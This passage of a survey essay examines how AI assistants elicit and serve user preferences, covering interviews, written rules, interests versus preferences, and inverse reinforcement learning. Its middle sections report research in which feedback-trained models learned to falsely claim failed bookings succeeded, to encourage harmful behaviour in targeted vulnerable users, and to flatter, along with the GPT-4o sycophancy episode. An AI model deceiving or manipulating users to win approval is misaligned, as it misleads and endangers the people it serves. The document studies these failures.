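CAPE will misjudge someone who wants detail but dislikes worked examples, unless it happens to ask about both. Careless questions can also make responses worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences produced a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

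### Interviews

A language model can also interview users in ordinary sentences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. GPT-4 asked some of them to judge example cases and asked others yes-or-no or open-ended questions. A comparison group instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

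The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the bread study was too small to be sure. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 people, so the evidence for interviewing is modest.

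The email-address task gives a stronger reason to doubt written instructions, because participants' paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information at all. Li, Tamkin and colleagues say this difference could be noise, but they also found people who had misdescribed their preferences. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about example cases was the only interview method that clearly helped in this task. An assistant might therefore learn more from Ana by showing her a draft and asking "Would you have wanted to see this first?" than by asking for her policy on email.

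### Training an assistant to ask

Telling a model to ask questions is easy, but getting it to ask at the right time is harder. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to judge each reply by where the conversation was likely to lead. During training, another language model played a user with a hidden goal and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average, over several such continuations, of

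task success − min(λ × length, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction

Length is the number of tokens, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. A clarifying question adds nothing to task success at first, but it can score well if the answer leads to a better result two turns later.

The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 11.0% of a set of hard maths problems in conversation with a simulated user. Instructing it to ask questions raised this to 12.5%, and the new training raised it to 16.5%. In a study, 201 crowd workers each wrote a document with one of the three versions. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied, and they finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model and 15.6% faster than those with the version only told to ask questions. One person complained that this last version asked the same questions "over and over". A user of the trained model similarly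 said it asked for information they had already given.

On a separate test that mixed ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. If one request in ten is ambiguous, the trained model does better overall only when the benefit of a useful question is more than about 5.6 times the harm of a needless one. The benefit might be that large when a question prevents an email Ana hasn't approved from being sent, but it wouldn't be for a choice between two fonts.

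### Turning answers into written rules

Answers are more useful if users don't have to repeat them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write custom instructions, which the assistant receives with each new request. Ana can write her rule about email there once. But users have to think of the rules themselves, and a blank box gives them little help.

CLIPR, a system from Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, writes the rules for them. It works in four steps:

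1. It looks at sample requests that have several acceptable answers and works out which preferences would decide between them, such as hot or cold drinks.
2. It asks the user about those preferences until it judges that it knows enough or has used up its questions.
3. It turns the answers into a short numbered list of rules, which it applies to later requests.
4. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If accuracy falls unusually far, it can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on past decisions.

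Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR on kitchen tasks, along with GATE and CIPHER, a system that learns from users' edits. The percentages below show how often each system chose what the participant wanted:

| | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those it had asked about | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR's lead over GATE wasn't statistically significant. CLIPR may do better on familiar tasks partly because it writes rules down, while GATE works from the raw transcript of its interview. But CLIPR, unlike GATE, also gets feedback on its decisions and can ask again. Participants rated CLIPR as taking less effort than the other two.

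In simulations, models also often did about as well with rules written by another model as with their own, and sometimes better. A user who changes assistants could therefore take a list of rules along, which isn't possible with an embedding. But a short list has limits. CLIPR put household objects where a simulated user wanted them only 47.8% of the time, although that was the best result of any method tested.

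### Unforeseen cases, tiresome questions and old rules

No list covers every case. Ana wrote "every email" in her rule, but if the assistant accepts a calendar invitation, the calendar program may send an email by itself. She probably didn't think of that, but she didn't need to, because the assistant can use the rule where it clearly applies and Horvitz's calculation where it doesn't. If it asks her, it can add her answer to the list. People are often better at judging a case in front of them than at foreseeing it, as the .edu address suggests.

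Questions are also a burden, and Ben delegates to avoid them. A standing instruction may take him the least effort. If each question takes him twenty seconds, he recovers the minute he spent writing "Move routine meetings without asking me" after three requests. But this helps only people who are willing to write instructions, and everyone else still depends on the default or on what the assistant infers.

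Rules also go out of date. Ana may write hers in the first week and trust the assistant completely by the sixth month. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and their safeguard against bad revisions could make a change of mind harder to register. Suppose CLIPR has correctly shown Ana 30 drafts under her old rule, and she then decides she no longer wants to see them. A new rule that replaces the old one would be wrong about those 30 past decisions, so CLIPR would reject it until 30 newer decisions supported it. When simulated users deliberately contradicted their own preferences, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. The safeguard is therefore useful against misleading answers, but it can't distinguish them from a sincere change of mind.

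Ana could fix the problem in seconds by deleting the rule herself. The strongest argument for written preferences is that the user can see what the assistant has inferred and correct it. One participant in the CLIPR study said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system wrote a rule against caffeinated drinks "after lunch". For someone who finishes lunch at 1 pm, that rule would wrongly exclude coffee for an hour, but they could spot the mistake and change two words. If a reward model had learned the same mistake, the user would see only that the assistant had stopped suggesting coffee.

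This works only if users read the list. In the CLIPR study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, but they could agree without checking every word, and few people would check a list of two hundred rules. The assistant also has to follow the list, which a later section covers. If it also keeps a hidden profile, Ana could delete a rule and see no change in what the assistant does.

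## Serving users' interests rather than the preferences they show

Ana can correct a written rule that misstates what she wants, but what she wants may itself rest on a mistake or be bad for her. On the fifth view, the assistant should then serve her interests, or what she would want if she had adequate information and had reflected on it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that satisfying revealed preferences is not enough, because people's preferences can be misinformed, harmful or shaped by what they have learned to expect.

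### Six readings of one request

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, separates six things that an assistant could try to satisfy. Suppose Ana writes, "Clear my Thursday afternoon, I need to finish the budget report." Her calendar shows physiotherapy at two, a call at three with a junior colleague whom she promised to help before his job interview, and an hour at four that she has marked "budget report". She hasn't yet read an email saying that the report's deadline has moved to the following week. The six readings of Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, then give six different afternoons:

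| What the assistant follows | What it keeps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing | The hour for the report is part of the afternoon she said to clear. |
| Intentions | The report hour | She wants time to write. |
| Revealed preferences | The call | Before past deadlines she skipped physiotherapy and ignored her report hours, but she never missed a call. |
| Considered preferences | Physiotherapy and the call | If she had read the email, she would write the report next week. |
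| Interests | Physiotherapy | Her shoulder needs treatment, and after four late nights she needs rest. |
| Values | The call and the report hour | Her own time is hers to spend, but she ought to keep her promise. |

Gabriel finds a fault in each. Literal instructions can fail, as when a program that had learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles forever and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids this problem, but an intention can rest on false information, as Ana's does. An assistant that works quickly will also often have to act before its user has formed any intention.

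Revealed preferences are hard to infer, as the next section explains, but Gabriel's deeper objection is that they have no clear authority even when an assistant infers them correctly. Ignorance or addiction, for example, can lead people to choose things that harm them. People who have had few opportunities may also come to want less. If no employer has ever let Ana refuse an evening meeting, she may accept every one, and an assistant that learns from her calendar will keep scheduling them.

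Considered preferences are free of the errors that come from missing facts and poor reasoning. To follow them, though, an assistant has to correct for mistakes in a user's behaviour without being able to observe what the user would want if they were informed and reasoned well. Considered preferences can also go against a user's interests. Ana might know exactly what skipping physiotherapy does to her shoulder and still want to skip it. Some philosophers reply that rational people wouldn't pursue worthless goals, such as spending a life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals are worthless.

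Gabriel thinks people agree more widely about interests, which include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. But interests leave out what Ana owes to others, so an assistant that served only her interests would cancel a call she promised to make. He therefore favours principles drawn from people's values, which can let the user direct the assistant within limits. That leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to apply. It proposes defining them more narrowly, as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. A developer could find these by asking Ana what mattered to her in a choice she has made.

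### Standards for the role of an assistant

Preferences may be the wrong target even for a user who never makes mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as the need arises. On this view, Ana has no ranking of physiotherapy against budget reports until she works one out on Thursday from her concern for her health, her job and her promise.

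In a narrow task like buying groceries, a user can easily weigh quality against price, and a single reward function summarises her wishes well enough. It doesn't do so over several years of her life, because some of her options may be impossible to compare, and her preferences will change as she learns new things or takes up a new way of living.

Giving the assistant a different reward function for each context is an obvious fix, but an assistant that adds up its reward across contexts has an incentive to keep the user in the ones where its reward is highest. If it gets a reward of 1 for each meeting it moves but only 0.5 on average for each budget analysis, because the work is harder, it gains by steering Ana towards asking about meetings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes within any series of requests but has no preference between one series and another. They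 concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

Their positive proposal starts from what developers already do. Raters in RLHF mostly don't report what they would enjoy as users. They judge how well a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, so the training already teaches the assistant an approximation of that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have developers do this openly, with standards for good assistance that the people affected negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant

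- doesn't presume to know what the user prefers, or carry a preference from one context to another without good reason
- helps the user make an informed decision when options are hard to compare, and doesn't try to optimise the user's life
- respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them
- respects other people's preferences and values, and may refuse to harm them.

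The assistant still has to learn what Ana prefers, but the standards determine how it uses that knowledge. On Thursday it would tell her that the deadline has moved, remind her of the promise and ask whether she still wants the afternoon cleared.

Standards can conflict, though. Ana's health might seem to justify keeping the physiotherapy whatever she says, while respecting her judgement would mean letting her decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such questions for people to decide collectively, but for now developers write most of the standards.

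### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that keeps Ana's physiotherapy appointment against her instructions treats her as unfit to run her own life. It may also be wrong about what is good for her. Perhaps the exercises made her shoulder worse, and she never wrote that down. And if the developer decides what counts as a user's interest, the assistants of millions of people will follow one company's idea of a good life, which those people never agreed to.

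The best reply is that autonomy is itself one of a person's interests, so overruling Ana harms her even when the assistant is right about her shoulder. Suppose the assistant sees a 70% chance that keeping the appointment is worth 3 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −3, and that being overruled is itself worth −2 to her either way. Compared with cancelling as she asked, overruling her has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 − 2 = −0.8. Now suppose a reminder is itself worth −0.2 to her, and that she changes her mind half the time when the appointment would do her good and never when it wouldn't. Reminding her and then doing as she says has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.85, so it serves her interests better than overruling her or cancelling without a reminder.

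An assistant can often serve users' interests without overruling them. If Ana asks whether her report is any good, an honest answer gives her what she requested, even if she would have rated praise higher. The hard cases arise when a user knows the facts and still wants something harmful.

An assistant that follows its user's preferences can still be paternalistic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it overrules something she asked for. It may also have helped to change her mind, for instance by soothing her worries about her health.

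### When the assistant can change what the user wants

In an assistance game, the user's reward parameter θ is hidden but fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the assistant change it. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that action a turns state s and parameter θ into s′ and θ′. Each θ covers everything that affects how the user judges the assistant's actions, including beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function. To separate the problem from that of learning preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them.

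In their simplest example, Diana is lying on the couch and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. After a nudge she is energised at the next step. If the trainer does nothing, she is tired. Her reward functions are:

| | Nudge | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | −100 | 10 |
| Diana when energised | 100 | −100 |

Diana starts out tired. If the trainer nudges her three times, the rewards she feels at each step add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives her 30. Judged by the preferences she has when tired, the same two plans score −300 and 30. Over H steps, the rewards she feels total 100H − 200 with nudging and 10H without it, so a trainer that maximises this total will nudge her whenever it plans for three steps or more. Diana may be grateful for this, or she may have had good reason to want to be left alone.

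The same numbers also fit a man whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first conspiracy video, then wants more. An objective that depends only on the numbers must treat him and Diana alike, although many people would welcome the trainer's influence and condemn the other assistant's. Deciding which changes are legitimate therefore requires something beyond the reward functions.

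Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column gives each one's choice for Diana over three steps:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Diana | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Nudge | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Nudge | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in the user's first preferences |
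| Natural shifts | What the user's would have been without the assistant | Do nothing | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but preferences must develop as they would have without the assistant | Do nothing | Forbids help that works by changing preferences, such as teaching or therapy |
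| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no planning ahead | Do nothing | Still allows quick influence and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the user, picked by the developer | Depends on the pick | Requires the developer to know which version is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible version's, each of which must do at least as well as with no assistance | Do nothing | Often allows nothing but inaction |

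Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them.

An assistant held to the user's initial preferences gets no credit for changing them, but it can end up serving preferences the user no longer has. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to stay in it because his former self would have approved.

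Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait destroys trust. But longer planning also makes it worthwhile for the system to influence users gradually, as it does from the third step in Diana's case.

These toy examples show only that each objective can fail. Comparing 100 with 30 also assumes that Diana's tired and energised selves score on the same scale, which is as doubtful as it was for Ana and Ben. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being influenced. Diana could state one in writing by telling the trainer to push her twice a week even if she complains. That would be good evidence that the nudges are legitimate, though she may, like Alice, withdraw permission exactly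 when it matters.

### Training on users' approval

Training can produce this kind of influence without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful ways to earn approval.

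One set of simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to return to drugs or violence.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Suppose that, of 100 users, two approve of encouragement and 98 approve of sound advice. Sound advice for all earns 98 thumbs-up and encouragement for all earns two, but a model that can tell the users apart earns 100, so training favours telling them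 apart. A model has far less information about an anonymous paid rater than about a user with a long history. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse if each user has a separately trained model.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the assistant then replaced its lies about the booking with subtler attempts to discourage the user from travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

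When Williams and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is a reason to worry about letting an assistant override its user's wishes for the sake of their well-being, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the models produced their answers.

These findings support only limited conclusions because the users were simulated. Real people may seldom reward such advice. In some settings the researchers had also described the vulnerable users as gullible, though they report that the result held without this description. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that RLHF can train a model to mislead human raters about its answers to factual and coding questions.

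### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper, a milder version of the problem reached the public. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

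The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI said it had seen cases in which information stored in memory increased sycophancy, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

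OpenAI had released the new model after its automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation aimed at sycophancy and went by the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics looked good.

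This is OpenAI's own early account of its mistake, and because the company made the changes at the same time, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, it is evidence that approval can be a poor guide to users' interests, since real users preferred a model that the company soon judged bad for them. The users in the trial may have changed their minds with time, and OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If that was the whole problem, better data on users' long-term preferences might have prevented it, without a separate theory of their interests.

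### How much approval favours agreement

Researchers at Meta have since checked whether people generally prefer to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or challenge. Telling Ana that her sums are correct isn't sycophancy if they are correct. They used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human judgements, then calculated how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable one:

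| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring, because those judges were real users choosing answers for themselves, as ChatGPT's users do when they rate a response thumbs up or thumbs down. They favoured agreement most strongly when the stakes were high. However, the three datasets contain different conversations, so the differences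 in their results don't come only from who was judging.

Written standards can also lead an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to grade responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than it did after training with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result still matters for proposals to replace preferences with role-based standards, because "be supportive" is an obvious standard for an assistant.

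### What a stored profile does

Suppose Ana's assistant has recorded that she often feels undermined at work. She writes about a colleague, "He only moved the meeting to make me look disorganised." The record makes it easy for the assistant to agree with her, but the colleague may have moved the meeting for another reason, such as a dentist's appointment.

To measure such effects, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular simulated user and designed to get a model to agree, and sent them to 14 models with different material before each message. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect they found. Earlier conversation that revealed personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. A long stretch of impersonal analytical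 text lowered it slightly. The increase therefore seems to come not from the length of the history but from the personal material in it, which is what an assistant's memory is meant to store.

The messages were built to provoke sycophancy, so the result doesn't mean that memory spoils seven in every hundred ordinary answers. Each model wrote only one reply, so we don't know whether the effect grows or fades over months with the same user. The experiment scored the replies but didn't test whether anyone believed or acted on them, so it can't show how much harm a sycophantic answer does to a real user.

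Not every model behaves this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles. Information about the user didn't make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic either. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. That statement therefore looks out of date for assistants in general, though it may hold for some models.

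Memory also makes it possible for an assistant to agree falsely that it remembers something the user never told it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for over-personalisation, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant. If Ana writes, "As I said last month, my physiotherapist is happy for me to miss sessions," and the assistant has no record of this, it should say so before it cancels Thursday's appointment.

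An assistant can do all this and still remember its users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that in a political discussion, for example, a model can recognise the user's views and still introduce others where appropriate. Similarly, Ana's assistant can remember that she likes short, blunt feedback and tell her bluntly that the budget report doesn't add up.

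## Whether behaviour reveals what a person wants

Several nights a week, Ben reads the news on his phone until two in the morning. An assistant that learns from his behaviour could conclude that he values news, and find him more of it. It could also conclude that he wants to sleep but fails to stop reading, and offer to lock the news app at eleven. If his behaviour can't show which is true, the assistant has to ask him, or rely on somebody's standard of what is good for him.

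### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for inferring the reward function in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the person behaves optimally.

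Their test for whether a reward function fits, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, is

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ gives the chances of moving from each state to every other after the person's usual action, and P_a gives them after action a. γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards, so the condition means that switching to another action never leads to a higher expected total.

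If every state has a reward of 5 and γ = 0.9, every state is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and no action is better than any other. This reward function therefore fits Ben's reading until two, and it would fit just as well if he went to bed at nine. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and preferring small rewards that are zero in most states. This rules out the constant reward function, but it also favours reward functions that make Ben's behaviour look as good as possible, so the result will never indicate that he is making a mistake.

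The noisily rational model also rules out a constant reward function, which would predict that Ben reads or sleeps at random. Watching him in different circumstances helps further. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studied an assistant that could change the layout of a maze while a person walked to a goal the assistant didn't know. By choosing more informative layouts, the assistant estimated the reward function much better than it could from a fixed maze. Similarly, Ben's assistant could check whether he still reads late before an early flight. But if he does, he may value news very highly or be very bad at stopping.

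### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An assistant sees only the result, p(R), and many pairs give the same result:

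| Explanation | What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| He values news | To read until two | Does what he wants |
| He fails to stop | To sleep at eleven | Keeps going while there is another headline |
| He acts from habit | Nothing in particular | Reads until two whatever he wants |
| He always errs | To avoid the news | Does what he wants least |

The last two are absurd, but they predict his behaviour as well as the others do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation. The assistant also has no safe option, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least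 half the worst possible loss.

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data, doesn't work here. The paper measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function makes this program produce Ben's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is about that simple, because it consists of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. In another empty explanation, which is just as simple, whatever Ben does is worth 1 to him, everything else is worth 0, and he picks the highest number.

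The true explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify Ben's errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to specify by how much. The two authors only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex, but they don't need this to show that choosing the simplest explanation won't reliably reveal what Ben wants. Every pair of planner and rewards has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses all the rewards and has the planner reverse them back. So even if the true explanation were the simplest, one in which Ben wants the opposite would be almost as simple.

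The argument also applies to speech. If Ben says "I wish I'd gone to bed", that is more behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner fits it too. Asking him helps only if the assistant assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their wants. This assumption is reasonable, but the assistant can't derive it from behaviour alone. The theorem isn't a reason to prefer asking over watching, because both depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

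People often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so this agreement must depend on shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let an assistant infer the rest from data.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

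Assistants are usually designed to assume that people either choose perfectly or are noisily rational. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inference fails. An assistant that assumes perfect choice can't safely tolerate any kind of departure. One that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate occasional slips, because the inferred reward function still identifies the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. If Ben wants to sleep but fails to stop on most nights, that condition doesn't hold, and the assistant will mistake his most common error for his preference.

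An error in β, the measure of how reliably a person chooses, is harmless here, because it doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks one way of behaving against another. An error about how much the person cares about the future can be serious. Suppose another hour of news is worth 2 to Ben tonight and costs him some amount of tiredness tomorrow, to which he gives a weight of γ. He reads on 73% of the time, so with β = 1 the noisily rational model gives

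2 − γ × cost = 1

An assistant that assumes γ = 0.9 infers a cost of 1.1 and concludes that the hour is worthwhile even if tomorrow counts in full, since 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. If γ is really 0.4, the cost is 2.5, and the hour leaves him worse off by 0.5. Researchers can't look up the right value, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor, γ, might not give nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where one reverses the other's ranking. Any error in γ, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, and so can any error about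 what the person's actions lead to. A small error in γ has a larger effect when consequences are distant. For example, a reward 100 steps away gets a weight of 0.37 if γ is 0.99 but 0.13 if it is 0.98, so confusing the two values changes the inferred reward by a factor of 2.8.

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from nearly opposite reward functions. If Ben reads the news late on 50.1% of nights, a tiny error in the model can make a slight preference for bed look like a slight preference for news. That mistake does him little harm if he is almost indifferent. But a careless user with strong preferences can also choose each option about half the time, and the same mistake would do that user much more harm.

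These results concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate note that an assistant could avoid some of the errors by considering only certain kinds of reward function, as long as the true one is among them. The danger is also smaller for tasks with few distant consequences, such as wording Ben's emails, because γ hardly matters there. But γ matters a great deal for sleep, savings and health.

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had. If Ben was waiting up for a call from a colleague in Singapore, going to bed wasn't an option, and he may have read the news only to pass the time. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

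### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, put one common error into a model. They compare it to eating most of a bowl of crisps at a party while hoping that the host won't refill it. A user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective side, which looks ahead. After each article, Ben's reflective side still wants another with probability q. With probability p, the article pulls his impulsive side on to the next one whether or not he wants it. A wanted article is worth v, and the time it takes is worth W to him in sleep. If he opens the app, then on average

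articles read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to Ben = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the articles he wants and the second covers those he reads after he has had enough. Suppose v is 4 and W is 1, and compare two news feeds:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance that he wants another article | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| p, chance that an article pulls him on | 0.5 | 0.8 |
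| Articles he wants | 5 | 2 |
| Articles he reads after that | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |
| Value to Ben | 14 | 2 |

Swapping p and q changes neither the average session length nor the probability of any particular length. An assistant could therefore learn no more about which feed Ben has from a record of ten million sessions than from a record of a thousand.

A developer who judges Feed B by time spent would keep making it harder to stop reading. Ben's sessions would lengthen to an average of 8 articles, at which point their value to him would be 0. If they grew any longer, he would stop opening the app, and his measured engagement, which had been rising steadily, would drop to zero.

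This problem doesn't depend on the developer's motives. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy, and they note that a browser plug-in working purely for the user would have the same problem if it had only engagement data. An assistant that Ben pays for would too. But it shouldn't steer him away from everything that holds his attention, because a gripping article may be a good one.

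The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that Ben can accurately predict how much he will get out of a session before he opens the app. It also assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, that his reflective side's preferences are his real ones. Someone who enjoys reading late could object that the pleasure counts too. This second assumption is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an assistant can't avoid making assumptions of that kind.

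### What can fill the gap

One reply is to build likely human errors into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. Suppose Ben's assistant considers only two explanations for his late nights reading news, that he values it or that he fails to stop, and gives each a probability of 50%. If both explanations predict the same late nights, a hundred more would not change the probabilities. But one afternoon he sets his phone to lock the news app at eleven. If 30% of people who fail to stop would do this, but only 3% of people who value late reading would, the probability that he fails to stop rises to 91%.

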